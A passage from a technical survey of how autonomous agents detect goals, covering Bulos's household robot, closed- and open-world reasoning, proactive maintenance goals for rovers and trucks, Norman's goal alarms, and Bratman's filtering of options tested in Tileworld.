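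This problem comes up easily in Prolog, the language of Bulos's robot. "Not" in Prolog is usually *negation as failure*, which means that "not P" succeeds when the program cannot prove P. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) criticised traditional logic programming because it cannot deal directly with incomplete information. They added a second kind of negation, so that a program can distinguish a statement it can prove false from one it merely cannot prove. In Bulos's illustration of the check, the belief table gives the door the value "unknown", where the other possible values are "open" and "closed". This works only if the table includes the door.

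The companion program uses a weaker check. It requires only that the robot not believe the recharger is out of order, so a broken recharger that the robot had never inspected would pass. Yet if the robot's location is missing when the program calculates the cost of the trip, the program prompts for it. The robot also stores only the facts that its designer has listed as worth storing, partly because some facts change too quickly to rely on. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that something is false, since the robot may have seen it and not stored it.

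The closed-world assumption was standard in classical planning, and it persisted in robotics. Weser, Off and Zhang (2010), in *HTN robot planning in partially observable dynamic environments*, complained that planners of the kind they studied still assumed a closed world and so could not account for unknown objects. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, consider the open-world assumption necessary in most realistic robotics, which seems right for a robot with partial knowledge of one room.

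### When to stop looking

An open-world agent treats every missing entry as unknown, so it may keep looking for something that isn't there. It also cannot record everything that is false, because the list would never end.

Golden and his co-authors solved this for a *softbot*, a software robot that works in the UNIX operating system by issuing commands. One command, `ls -a`, lists all the files in a directory. After running it, the softbot knows which files are there and also that there are no others. It stores the files in one database and, in another, a note that its information about this directory is complete. Golden and colleagues call this *local closed-world information*. To look up a statement, the softbot follows three steps:

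1. If the statement is in the database, return the recorded value, true or false.
2. If it is absent, but a note says that the information on this subject is complete, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

The household robot could do the same after inspecting every window in the room. If it has recorded two windows and noted that the list is complete, it can conclude that there is no third window to close. Without the note, it could not rule out a third window.

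The benefit can be large. Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of tasks, such as finding a file with more than 5,000 words that contains the word "theorem", and ran it with and without these notes:

| Tasks | Notes on completeness | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks, 13 of them solvable | With | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| | Without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
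| 14 tasks, all solvable | With | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | Without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without the notes, the softbot also failed to finish nine of the 36 tasks within the 100 seconds allowed for each. In a typical file search, it listed directories 16 times when it already had the information. The difference was greatest in the set with unsolvable tasks, where a softbot with the notes could determine that there was nothing left to find.

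This method suits a file system unusually well because one command gives a complete and accurate list. The planner assumes that its information is correct and that nothing changes without its knowledge, but in a house, somebody may open the door while the robot is recharging. The softbot partly handles this by attaching expiry times to its beliefs. In terms of Bulos's rule, when the belief that the door is closed expires, the goal changes from "maintain" back to "verify". How soon a belief should expire depends partly on how much effort it takes to check again.

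When an agent doesn't know a fact, looking first is not always best. If a user wants everyone in her group to be able to read all the files in a directory, the softbot can change all their permissions with one command, without finding out which files are there. Pryor and Collins discuss another case, from the planning literature. One of two identical packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in water disarms any bomb inside. The agent cannot tell which package has the bomb, but it can dunk both. Cassandra's basic method misses this plan because it requires a decision about which package to dunk, though a simple extension can find it. Looking may also be dangerous, since dropping a package to learn whether it contains the bomb could set the bomb off.

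A household robot could likewise push the door without looking first, if pushing a closed door does no harm. "Verify" is the better default when a mistaken action would be harmful or hard to undo, provided the robot can look safely.

### Desires that nobody wrote down

The check goes through a list of desires, so it misses any desire that isn't on the list. If the designer never thought about gas, the robot will not check whether the cooker is off. This is a serious objection, because goal-driven detection is meant to find what the sensors have not reported, and it can do so only where the designer foresaw the need to look. The problem is not limited to Bulos's robot. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) describes goal reasoning as selection from a predefined set of goals.

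An agent's list of desires need not be fixed. With the option-generation step that Agiollo and Omicini describe, a robot that learns a baby is asleep in the next room might acquire a desire for quiet. But this desire depends on a new belief. A robot with no belief about the gas cannot generate a desire to turn it off, so option generation has the same weakness as data-driven detection.

A better reply is to give the agent general desires. A designer can write "every window closed" without knowing how many windows the house has. Golden and colleagues' planner handles goals of this form, such as write-protecting all the files in a directory. If no single command will do the job, the planner first adopts the goal of getting a complete list of the files, then creates a separate goal for each one. Similarly, a household robot that doesn't know which windows the house has could survey them and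 then check each one against its beliefs, including a window that the designer never saw because the builders put it in last week.

This works only for objects the robot can find. *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?*, a set of slides from a robotics workshop, argues that conditions about "all" objects make sense only for known objects. Its example of a suitable goal is to remove all known objects from all known tables. That goal is achievable, but a robot could achieve it without clearing a table it hasn't noticed. Requiring a complete list of the room's contents would prevent this, but no command produces such a list.

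An agent also needs knowledge to apply a general desire. The desire that nothing in the house could hurt anyone covers gas leaks, but the robot will check the cooker only if it believes that cookers can leak gas and that gas is dangerous. The designer no longer has to anticipate every window and cooker, but still has to anticipate the kinds of things that can go wrong or give the robot a way to learn about them.

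## Acting on forecasts before a desire is violated

A robot can know everything about the current state of its room and still act too late. Suppose that at noon the window is open, the air is calm, and the robot wants no strong wind coming in. No new reading conflicts with that desire, and if the robot checks its desires against its current beliefs, it finds no conflict either. If a gale is due at one o'clock, the robot should close the window before then, but its beliefs about the present give it no reason to.

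The missing reason can come from an entry such as `strongWind(yes, 1300)` in the robot's separate database of beliefs about the future. Sensors cannot fill this database directly because they detect only present conditions. The entries come from another agent, as when the robot's master passes on a weather report, or from inference, as when the robot believes the sky is cloudy and infers that it may rain.

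*Anticipated data-driven detection* follows the same steps as ordinary data-driven detection but uses forecasts instead of current facts. For example, a forecast of strong wind activates the desire to keep the wind out, because the wind would threaten the motive of protection. The program then looks up a direct goal that serves this desire and lists closing the window, even though the air is still calm.

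In Bulos's trial run, the robot had a forecast of strong wind for the afternoon, and closing the window appeared on its list of goals with the forecast as the reason. But the cold and the rain had each put the same goal on the list. The run therefore shows that the program can match a forecast to a desire, but not that the forecast changes what the robot would do. Showing that would require a warm, dry day with strong wind forecast.

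The program also doesn't record when to act on a goal it detects. The robot had another goal of opening the window to freshen the air. On a dry, mild day, it could satisfy both desires by airing the room until shortly before the wind arrived. But a program that lists "open the window" and "close the window" without times will treat them as a conflict.

### Two meanings of "proactive"

Bulos describes both acting on forecasts and checking desires without a stimulus as proactive. In both cases the agent does something before an event forces it to, but an agent can have either ability without the other.

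A robot that never goes through its list of desires can act on the future only when somebody or something supplies a forecast. When the wind warning arrives, the robot matches it to a desire and closes the window in time. If the door has been open since before the robot started up, and nobody mentions it, the robot leaves it open.

A robot might review its desires every hour but store no beliefs about the future. Like Bulos's housekeeper, it would go to look at the door without any stimulus, which requires no prediction. But it would leave the window open until the wind was blowing in, because at every earlier check its beliefs would give it no reason to close the window.

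The two abilities differ because one concerns where the reasoning starts and the other concerns which beliefs the agent consults:

| | Beliefs about the present | Beliefs about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Start from data | It is raining, so close the window | Wind is due at 13:00, so close the window |
| Start from desires | The door should be closed: is it? | Power should last all afternoon: will it? |

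Acting on a forecast is therefore a kind of data-driven reasoning, even though people tend to associate foresight with goals. Bulos's four mechanisms leave out the question in the bottom right of the table because the goal-driven check uses only current beliefs. To answer that question, an agent must start from a desire and predict whether the desired state will last.

### Goals for later

Norman and Long (1995), in *Goal creation in motivated agents*, distinguished goals that an agent creates in reaction to a situation from those it creates in anticipation of one. They observed that researchers had studied reactive goals extensively but had not considered anticipatory goals in depth. A set of motives directs their agent, so it creates and ranks different goals as its circumstances change. An agent with a fixed collection of top-level goals, by contrast, is finished once it has achieved them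 all.

Norman's later doctoral thesis, *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (1997), separates the moment when an agent detects a reason for a goal from the moment when it should pursue the goal, which may be some time later. An agent that starts on every goal immediately will do some things far too early, but if it ignores goals that are not yet urgent, it may forget them. Norman therefore attaches an "alarm" to each goal, which determines when the planner considers it.

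Norman's agent can also generate goals in cycles, without either a surprise or a forecast. His test case is a simulated warehouse, where one of the agent's motives is to keep the warehouse fully stocked. Suppose a lorry comes to such a warehouse every Monday at nine. The agent can acquire the goal of clearing the loading bay every Monday at eight. Its behaviour will look like foresight even though it need not have any belief about the lorry, because whoever set the cycle knew the timetable. This works well while the timetable holds, but if the lorry starts coming on Tuesdays, an agent with only the cycle will keep clearing the bay on Mondays. An agent that infers its goals from a belief about the lorry can adjust when the belief changes.

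### Maintenance goals, reactive and proactive

The desire for power that lasts all afternoon is a typical *maintenance goal*, a goal of keeping a condition true. An agent can drop the goal of reaching a hilltop once it gets there, but it cannot drop the goal of having enough power just because it has enough power now. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, write such a goal as maintain(*C*, *π*, *R*, *P*, *S*, *F*), where:

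- *C* is the condition to keep true.
- *π* is a prediction mechanism, such as a program that works through the agent's plan in advance.
- *R* is a recovery goal, which restores *C* after a violation.
- *P* is a preventive goal, which keeps a violation from happening.
- *S* and *F* are conditions for success and failure, either of which ends the maintenance goal.

If *B* is the agent's set of beliefs and "⊨" means that a statement follows from them, the two forms of the goal are:

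```
reactive:   if B ⊨ ¬C,      adopt R
proactive:  if B ⊨ π(¬C),   adopt P
```

In the reactive form, the agent acts when its beliefs entail that *C* is false, while in the proactive form it acts when its beliefs and the prediction mechanism together entail that *C* will become false. An agent with no belief about its battery can derive neither statement, so it adopts neither *R* nor *P*. It first needs an observation goal to read the meter, which is the "verify" case of the desire check.

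Thangarajah and colleagues require both *R* and *P* to be goals of achieving a state, which the agent keeps until it reaches that state or finds it unreachable. This prevents the agent from repeatedly adopting and dropping the same goal. Suppose a rover predicts that its battery will run out and decides to recharge. With recharging in its plan, it now predicts that the battery will last. If it then dropped the preventive goal, it would return to its old plan, predict an empty battery again, and repeat the cycle. Because *P* is a goal in its own right, the rover keeps it until the battery is charged.

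In an example of the proactive form, three robots search for survivors of an air crash, and each has to return to base to recharge within four hours. One robot, Alpha, has 30 minutes of battery life left and considers resuming its search, but it would need at least 15 minutes to reach the right place. If the return journey takes as long, Alpha would have no time left to search, so it decides to recharge first, although its battery is not yet empty. A prototype of about 700 lines of Prolog carried out the scenario successfully. This shows that a program can follow the definitions, but not how much the prediction helped.

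### A rover, a battery and a false alarm

*Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a simulated Mars rover that recharges at a depot. Its battery holds 40 units, and each move normally uses one. The two forms of maintenance goal need different conditions. If the agent can predict its power consumption, the condition can simply be that the battery stays above zero. If it cannot, the condition needs a safety margin, such as keeping the battery above 20 units, so that the rover can still get back to the depot after a violation.

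Suppose the rover is four moves from the depot with 30 units left. It has to visit a site five moves farther from the depot, then return to the depot. On ordinary ground, it would take 5 units to get there and 9 to get back. But the rover receives a forecast that the five moves to the site cross soft sand, where each move takes 3 units.

The proactive rover calculates that it would need 15 units of battery to reach the site, 15 to recross the sand and 4 to reach the depot, a total of 34. It has 30, so it predicts an empty battery and recharges first. The reactive rover ignores the forecast and sets off. If the sand is soft, its battery falls to 27, 24, 21 and then 18 units. The drop to 18 violates its condition one move short of the site, so the rover turns around and reaches the depot with 2 units left. It then has to recharge and make the whole trip again.

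If the forecast is wrong and the ground is firm, the reactive rover simply visits the site and returns. The proactive rover has made a needless trip to the depot and back. The total power that each rover uses to visit the site and get home is:

| | Reactive rover | Proactive rover |
|---|---|---|
| Sand is soft | 66 units | 42 units |
| Ground is firm (false alarm) | 14 units | 22 units |

Acting on the forecast saves 24 units if the forecast is right and wastes 8 if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the sand is soft, acting saves more than it wastes on average when 24*p* is greater than 8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1/4. In general, if a correct alarm saves *s* and a false alarm wastes *w*, the agent should act when *p* is greater than *w*/(*w* + *s*). A forecast that is wrong more often than right can therefore still be worth acting on if a false alarm wastes less than a correct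 alarm saves.

The formal definition does not include this calculation, since *π*(¬*C*) either follows from the beliefs or does not. A designer has to decide how probable a violation must be before the prediction mechanism reports one. A low threshold would send the rover home on weak evidence of sand, while a high one would make it behave much like the reactive rover.

The rover could also check the forecast by driving one move towards the site and measuring the power used. If the ground is firm, it carries on and uses 14 units in all. If the sand is soft, it turns back and uses 48 units in all, including 6 extra for the check. This is less than the reactive rover uses when the sand is soft, and no more when the ground is firm. Checking is also better than recharging immediately unless the probability of soft sand is above four in seven, or about 57%. The comparison assumes that the first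 stretch of sand is like the rest. Even so, an uncertain forecast can justify an observation goal better than a preventive one.

### What happened when rovers looked ahead

*On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) introduced the rover scenario and proposed a reactive and a proactive way of handling the rover's battery. In the proactive method, the agent uses summaries of what its possible plans would do to predict whether adopting a goal would violate a maintenance condition. If it would, the agent can avoid or postpone the goal. Prevention need not involve extra action, since declining a trip protects the battery as well as recharging does. Duff, Thangarajah and Harland returned to the subject in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (2014), and Wu and colleagues follow them in treating a maintenance goal as a state to maintain for a period of time.

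Wu and colleagues compared the two 2006 methods with their own. Their rover moves on a 20 by 20 grid with the depot in the centre, and it has to visit between 1 and 15 randomly chosen locations. In the reactive versions, the condition is that the battery stays above 20 units. No cell is more than about 20 moves from the centre, so this margin is just enough to get the rover home from anywhere. In the proactive versions, the battery only has to stay above the number of moves the rover needs to get home from its current cell.

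Their own method adds a scheduler based on *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each action, the program simulates many possible continuations, ordering the steps of its tasks differently, and chooses the action that leads to the best results. They tested this scheduler with reactive and proactive maintenance goals, which gave four methods in all, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

All four methods completed every visit, so the comparison was about power use. The reactive method from 2006 used the most power, followed by the proactive method from 2006, the new scheduler with reactive goals, and finally the new scheduler with proactive goals.

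Proactive goals help partly by keeping the agent from turning back too early. Suppose a rover has 20 units of battery left, is 7 moves from the depot, and is 2 moves short of a site that is 9 moves from the depot. Under the 2006 reactive method it must go home first, so it needs 7 moves to the depot, 9 to the site and 9 back, or 25 in all. A rover that compares its battery with the distance home can finish the visit and return in 11. Here it recharges later than the reactive rover, because knowing the distance lets it do without most of the safety margin. In other cases it recharges sooner, because it can tell that it would otherwise have to turn back halfway to its next site.

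The scheduler made more difference than the choice between reactive and proactive goals. With the new scheduler, even the reactive rover used less power than the proactive rover from 2006, most clearly when there were many sites to visit. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the scheduler's ability to merge identical actions that serve different goals, as when a single move brings the rover closer to two sites. The "reactive" rover with this scheduler also simulates future violations, and is reactive only because it must wait for a violation to occur before starting a recovery plan. The results therefore do not show how an agent that predicts violations compares with one that does not.

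The rover's world is also unusually easy to predict. Every move uses exactly one unit of power, no storm or sand interferes, and the battery falls only because of the rover's own actions, so a false alarm like the one in the sand example cannot occur. The experiment is good evidence that an agent should use an accurate prediction of its own power consumption when it has one, but it provides little evidence about forecasts of events the agent does not control.

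### Trucks on flooded roads

White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017), in *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*, tested prediction in a simulation where trucks deliver cargo while landslips block roads, rain floods them, and some locations become dangerous. An agent cannot prevent these external changes by planning its own actions more carefully, but other agents can help. For example, bulldozers can clear blocked roads.

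Their system, CAMP-BDI, checks the agent's plan before the agent carries out its next step:

1. It takes the steps of the plan in order and estimates what the world will be like when each one begins, based on current beliefs and the expected effects of the earlier steps.
2. It checks whether the conditions that the step requires will hold, and whether the estimated chance of success is high enough.
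3. If it finds a problem, it changes the plan, either by adding steps that restore the missing conditions or by replacing the threatened part.

Suppose a truck's route ends with the road from F to M, and that road floods while the truck is still far away. CAMP-BDI can find another route immediately. An agent that replans only after a failure will drive to F, try the flooded road, and perhaps get stuck or damaged.

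The experiment compared CAMP-BDI with agents that replanned after failures and with agents that had no way of recovering. Each system had ten runs of 100 deliveries at each of four risk levels. The risk was the chance that a failed action would have lasting consequences, such as a damaged truck, destroyed cargo or a toxic spill on the road. The results at the lowest and highest levels were:

| | Risk | CAMP-BDI | Replanning after failure |
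|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 20% | About 95% | 61.9% |
| | 80% | About 95% | 26.6% |
| Planner calls per completed delivery | 20% | 9.91 | 5.62 |
| | 80% | 11.03 | 19.51 |
| Actions per completed delivery | 20% | 15.69 | 21.47 |
| | 80% | 16.88 | 29.31 |

The agents with no way of recovering completed 19.5% of their deliveries at the lowest risk and 8.6% at the highest.

Checking ahead took nearly twice as many planner calls per delivery as replanning when failures seldom did lasting damage, but fewer when they usually did. The second result needs care because the calls are divided by successful deliveries, and the replanning agents had few of those. Multiplying the averages suggests that CAMP-BDI still made about twice as many calls in total at the highest risk. It also completed more than three times as many deliveries, so the extra calls seem worthwhile unless computing time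 is very scarce.

The method that White and colleagues call proactive starts from the truck's existing belief that the road is flooded and works out what this means for a later step. It does not forecast the weather. The replanning agents use the same belief only after something goes wrong. An agent that reconsidered its route whenever it learned of a flood might do nearly as well as CAMP-BDI without estimating the conditions for every step, but the experiment did not include one. The lowest risk of lasting damage tested was 20%, so the results also do not cover a world in which failure is harmless, where replanning after a failure should look best.

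CAMP-BDI keeps an existing plan workable, whereas a maintenance goal keeps a desired condition true. White and colleagues compare CAMP-BDI's repairs to proactive maintenance goals that last only until the relevant step begins. For example, a truck needs the road from F to M to be dry because it plans to drive there, but if it finds another route, it no longer needs that road to be dry.

### When to act on a forecast

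Prediction is most useful when a violation would make recovery difficult. A rover with an empty battery cannot drive to the depot, so a reactive goal with the condition "above zero" would be useless. A Tech Briefs item describes a plan-monitoring system that at first detected violations only as they happened. Its developers then added the ability to predict them, and have applied the system to battery energy on a lunar rover, where an early warning gives operators more options.

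Other violations do so little harm that an agent can reasonably wait for them. A household robot that opens the door after the bell rings does nearly as well as one that predicts when visitors will come and stands by the door, and it needs no forecasting. White and colleagues allow for such cases by letting designers set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of action. With a threshold of zero, the program does not respond to low confidence in an action's success and can deal with any failure afterwards.

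A prediction also becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. In CAMP-BDI, each estimate assumes that the earlier steps will work as expected, so an error about the second step carries over to the tenth. A landslip may block a road after the program has judged it safe. White and colleagues suggest limiting how many steps ahead an agent checks, though the best limit would depend on how quickly its surroundings change. They also think a proactive agent will always need a way to recover from failures, because some changes happen during an action, when it is too late to prevent them.

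An agent that can safely delay acting may get a better forecast by waiting. The robot that expects wind at 13:00 can close the window quickly, so it can let in fresh air until a few minutes before then and may get a corrected forecast in the meantime. For the rover near the depot, every move towards the site increases the energy needed to return and recharge, so it has a reason to decide early even though it would know more later.

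## Running both kinds of reasoning in one agent

Bulos has the household robot detect goals in four ways side by side. It responds to current data, responds to forecasts, checks its desires against its beliefs, and accepts *prescribed* goals from another agent. The robot both responds to data and checks its desires because it would miss a door that had been open all along if it only waited for new data, and it might be slow to answer the doorbell if it only checked its desires.

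All four mechanisms add the goals they detect to one list, which goes on to the later stages of goal formulation. Bulos describes the mechanisms as running continuously and in parallel, but the test program ran on a serial machine, so they must have taken turns. This hardly matters with ten pieces of information to process. On a robot looking after a busy house, running one mechanism would leave less time for the others.

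### Orders from another agent

Bulos stores each order as a desire paired with the direct goal that serves it. For example, the robot's master may ask it to turn off the lights to get suitable lighting. Storing the desire lets the robot notice when the order no longer has a purpose, or find another way to satisfy the desire. The robot checks whether an order is valid before storing it, and pursues only tasks it can carry out.

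Prescribed goals compete with the robot's own needs. Morignot and Hayes-Roth, in *Why does an Agent Act*, built an office robot that had to balance the two. It has five motivations: keeping its battery charged, staying safe, fulfilling other agents' requests, finishing its own jobs, and exploring. The program rates each reasoning step *k* that it could take next by adding up the contributions of the motivations *m*:

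rating(*k*) = Σ *w*ₘ × *s*ₘ × *r*ₖₘ

Here *w* is the weight of the motivation, *s* is its current strength, and *r* is the relevance of the step's goal to it. Suppose the battery motivation has a weight of 2, the request motivation has a weight of 1, and each step is fully relevant to one motivation and irrelevant to the rest. If the strengths are 0.3 for the battery and 0.8 for a request, planning to recharge scores 0.6 and planning the delivery scores 0.8. Once the strength of the battery motivation rises to 0.6, planning to recharge scores 1.2 and the agent chooses it instead.

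The robot also creates its own goals. When a need passes a threshold and no current goal would satisfy it, the program generates one that would. In one scenario, people asked the robot to fetch a book and then to deliver five copies of a paper, and it made a longer plan to cover both. When the battery need passed its threshold partway through, the robot went to the nearest electrical outlet, recharged, and returned to the errands. Morignot and Hayes-Roth presented this as a demonstration of feasibility. They had not yet defined a measure of performance, so they could not say whether one set of weights worked better than another.

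### What the test run produced

Bulos's trial run, with its eight current facts, one forecast and one order, used all four mechanisms. The printed results include these entries:

| Direct goal | Mechanism | Motive | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | Current data | Self-preservation | Sufficient power supply |
| Close the window | Current data | Comfort | Suitable temperature |
| Close the window | Current data | Protection | No rain coming in |
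| Close the window | Forecast | Protection | No strong wind coming in |
| Turn up the air conditioner | Current data | Comfort | Suitable temperature |
| Open the window | Current data | Comfort | Suitable air quality |
| Open the door | Current data | Attending to callers | Doorbell not ringing |
| Turn off the lights | Prescribed | Obedience | None given |
| Observe threats from outside | Goal-driven | Protection | No threat coming in |
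| Observe the lights | Goal-driven | Economy | No spending on electricity |

Two mechanisms produced the goal of closing the window, for three reasons in all, and there is only one reason to open it. Counting reasons would not settle the conflict, because the air might be bad enough to outweigh a cold room and a wet carpet. The door presents a similar problem, since the robot has stored entries for both closing it to keep out the rain and opening it for the caller.

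In such cases, the robot's meta-goal of resolving conflicts becomes active, but it only adds another task. The priority-setting stage, which Bulos planned as later work, would choose between the two goals.

The order to turn off the lights came without a reason, so the robot could only record it under obedience. If its master then settled down to read, the robot could not tell whether the order was meant to save electricity or to help somebody sleep.

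Current data goes at the top of the list and the goal-driven check goes at the bottom, which could also affect what the robot does. If the robot worked down the list in order, each ring of the bell would go ahead of everything already on it, and on a busy day the robot might never get to its goal of observing the lights. The later priority stage could prevent this, but only if it sorts the whole list.

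The run is one partial simulation with no measurements or comparisons, so it shows only that four mechanisms can add to the same list. Whether a robot needs all four depends on what each would miss on its own.

### Five ways for a door to be a problem

Suppose the robot wants the door closed at all times. The door can then go wrong in five ways, which call for different mechanisms:

| Situation | Mechanism that catches it |
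|---|---|
| *A newly sensed violation*: the robot sees the door swing open. | Current data |
| *An old violation whose goal was dropped*: the robot saw the open door an hour ago, but lost the goal of closing it when the phone rang. | Goal-driven check |
| *An unknown state*: the robot has no belief about the door. | Goal-driven check, which produces an observation goal |
| *A satisfied desire that is forecast to fail*: the door is closed, but the robot expects the wind to blow it open this afternoon. | Anticipated data |
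| *A false belief that the desire is satisfied*: the door is open, but the robot believes it is closed. | None |

The dropped goal is easy to overlook because data-driven detection worked the first time. If the sensor reports only changes, a door that stays open produces no further reading. The robot still believes the door is open, but nothing makes it use that belief until it next reviews its desires.

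In the last case, all three of the robot's own mechanisms fail because they rely on its beliefs. Its master might notice the open door and order the robot to close it, but this would help only if the robot accepts the order. Bulos does not specify how the robot checks an order's validity, and a check that rejected pointless tasks would reject this one because the robot falsely believes the door is closed.

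### What it costs to keep checking

If the goal-driven check finds problems that nothing else finds, it may seem best to run it constantly. Suppose that the robot has 20 desires and needs two seconds for each. These are invented figures. Looking up a belief takes a computer far less than two seconds, but the robot may need that long to point a camera at the door. A complete check then takes 40 seconds:

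| Time between checks | Share of the robot's time | Mean delay before it finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7% | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 67% | Half a minute |

The mean delay is half the interval between checks because the door is as likely to open just after a check as just before the next one. To cut the delay to a tenth, the robot must therefore spend ten times as long checking. At one check a minute, it has only 20 seconds of each minute left for closing doors.

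The best interval depends on how much harm a delay does. Let *C* be the length of a check in hours and *T* the interval between checks. Let *r* be the number of violations per hour that only a check would find, and let *w* be the harm of leaving one undetected for an hour, measured in hours of the robot's working time. The total cost per hour is then:

*C*/*T* + *rwT*/2

The first part is the time spent checking and the second is the harm from delay. Their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*C*/*rw*). If such a violation happens once every ten hours and an hour's delay is as bad as losing two hours of work, the robot should check every 20 minutes. If the delay is four times as harmful, it should check every 10 minutes. With better sensors it should check less often, because fewer violations would be found only by a check.

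The robot also doesn't have to check every desire equally often. If it checks its two most urgent desires every minute and the other 18 every ten minutes, checking takes about 13% of its time. The urgent desires still get the half-minute delay, but the robot spends only a fifth of the time it would need to check all 20 every minute.

### Alarms

Norman's alarms determine when an agent considers a goal and also limit how much it has to think about at once. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long give each goal an intensity that changes over time, and the agent considers a goal only when its intensity reaches a threshold. For a goal with a deadline, the agent estimates how long the work will take and subtracts this from the deadline to find the latest sensible starting time. It also sets an earliest time, before which the intensity is zero. Between these two times, the intensity rises linearly to a maximum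 that reflects the goal's importance.

Suppose a customer will collect frozen food from a warehouse at 15:00. The order takes an hour to prepare, and the food will spoil if the agent begins before 12:00. The intensity rises from 0 at 12:00 to 1 at 14:00. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent considers the order at 13:00.

The threshold is the same for all goals and rises as the agent becomes busier. If it is 0.9, the agent does not think about the order until 13:48. Existing commitments make the agent consider goals earlier. If it has already committed to a half-hour job, it evaluates the alarm as if the time were half an hour later, so with a threshold of 0.5 it thinks about the order at 12:30.

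The alarm's intensity also rises temporarily when an immediately available action could achieve the goal, or when there is a danger, such as a customer arriving early. A goal that the agent found some time ago can therefore become urgent because of new data, or just because time has passed. Once the agent takes up a goal, the intensity drops and then builds up again, which prompts the agent to reconsider the goal.

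Norman and Long illustrate this with a warehouse agent that has two goals, filling an order and restocking. At time 20, the customer arrives early. The alarm for the order jumps above the threshold, and the agent starts on it. The extra work raises the threshold, so the agent does not respond when the restocking alarm reaches its maximum at about time 35. It finishes the order at time 38, the threshold falls, and the agent considers restocking at time 50.

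Here the delay does no harm, but a permanently busy agent could put off restocking until the shelves were empty, because the goal's intensity has a maximum and the threshold can stay above it. The method also depends on the agent's estimates, since an agent that allows one hour for an order that takes two will start too late. Norman and Long implemented alarms in the simulated warehouse. Their example shows how the mechanism behaves, but not whether the agent does better with it.

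### Filtering out distractions

Alarms determine when a goal gets the agent's attention. A related problem is how easily a new option should make the agent reconsider a decision. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that the world may change while an agent is thinking. If the agent reconsiders every possibility at every moment, its conclusions may be out of date by the time it reaches them.

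In their design, new options come from two sources. One component works out how to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options in response to changes in the environment. Each option then goes through a filter with two parts:

- The *compatibility filter* checks whether the option fits the agent's existing plans. If it does, the agent considers it.
- The *filter override* looks for conditions important enough to justify reopening a plan. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against what it had intended to do. Otherwise, the agent ignores it.

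The compatibility filter protects intentions that the agent already has, whereas the filter in the cycle that Agiollo and Omicini describe produces intentions. The compatibility filter must take much less computation than full deliberation to be useful. For example, it could check only for overlapping times. A household robot that intends to recharge from two to three o'clock would then ignore a suggestion to dust the shelves at half past two, but an override would still make it attend to smoke.

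Bratman and colleagues describe an agent as *cautious* when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and as *bold* when it carries on. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot sent to fix a computer display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one. Whether it pays to reconsider depends on what it finds on arrival:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
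|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast off. | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable. | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the decision took time |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon. | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, because thinking changed nothing |
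| There is a spare tube, which is worse than Rosie's. | Uses its own tube | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy. | Uses its own tube | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would hold up important work. | Uses its own tube | Yes |

An ideal agent would reconsider only when doing so led to a worthwhile change. But as Bratman and colleagues point out, an agent that could tell this in advance would not need to deliberate, because it could just choose the new option. A designer therefore has to accept some mistakes and decide which kind to risk. Rosie should usually reconsider before replacing a picture tube if tubes are expensive, but should use the replacement it brought if the available ones are nearly alike.

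Bulos's desire check would fill a gap in this design. An agent may give up a plan because it no longer seems possible, but still have the desire behind it. If the plan was a step towards something else the agent intends, the agent will look for another way to achieve that. Otherwise, Bratman and colleagues expect the desire to lead to new deliberation when a suitable opportunity arises. An agent that also checked its desires at intervals could deliberate without waiting for such an opportunity.

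### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers used Tileworld to test how much commitment is useful. Pollack and Ringuette built this simulation to compare ways of controlling an agent's reasoning (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). The agent earns points by moving tiles around a grid to fill holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as it works, and the experimenter can control how quickly this happens. The faster the changes, the more likely a plan to fill a particular hole is to become useless before the agent gets there.

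*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. It found that performance depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had, and how likely its actions were to succeed.

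In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer version. The agent had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. It therefore had more to think about than in the original version, where all its main goals were of one kind and how it filled a hole did not affect its score.

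The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. Each of the 154 combinations had 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived. Pollack compared their mean scores with a *t*-test, in which a larger *t* means that the difference is less likely to be due to chance. At some of the rates tested, the results were:

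| Rate of change | *t* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
| 3 | 3.13 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

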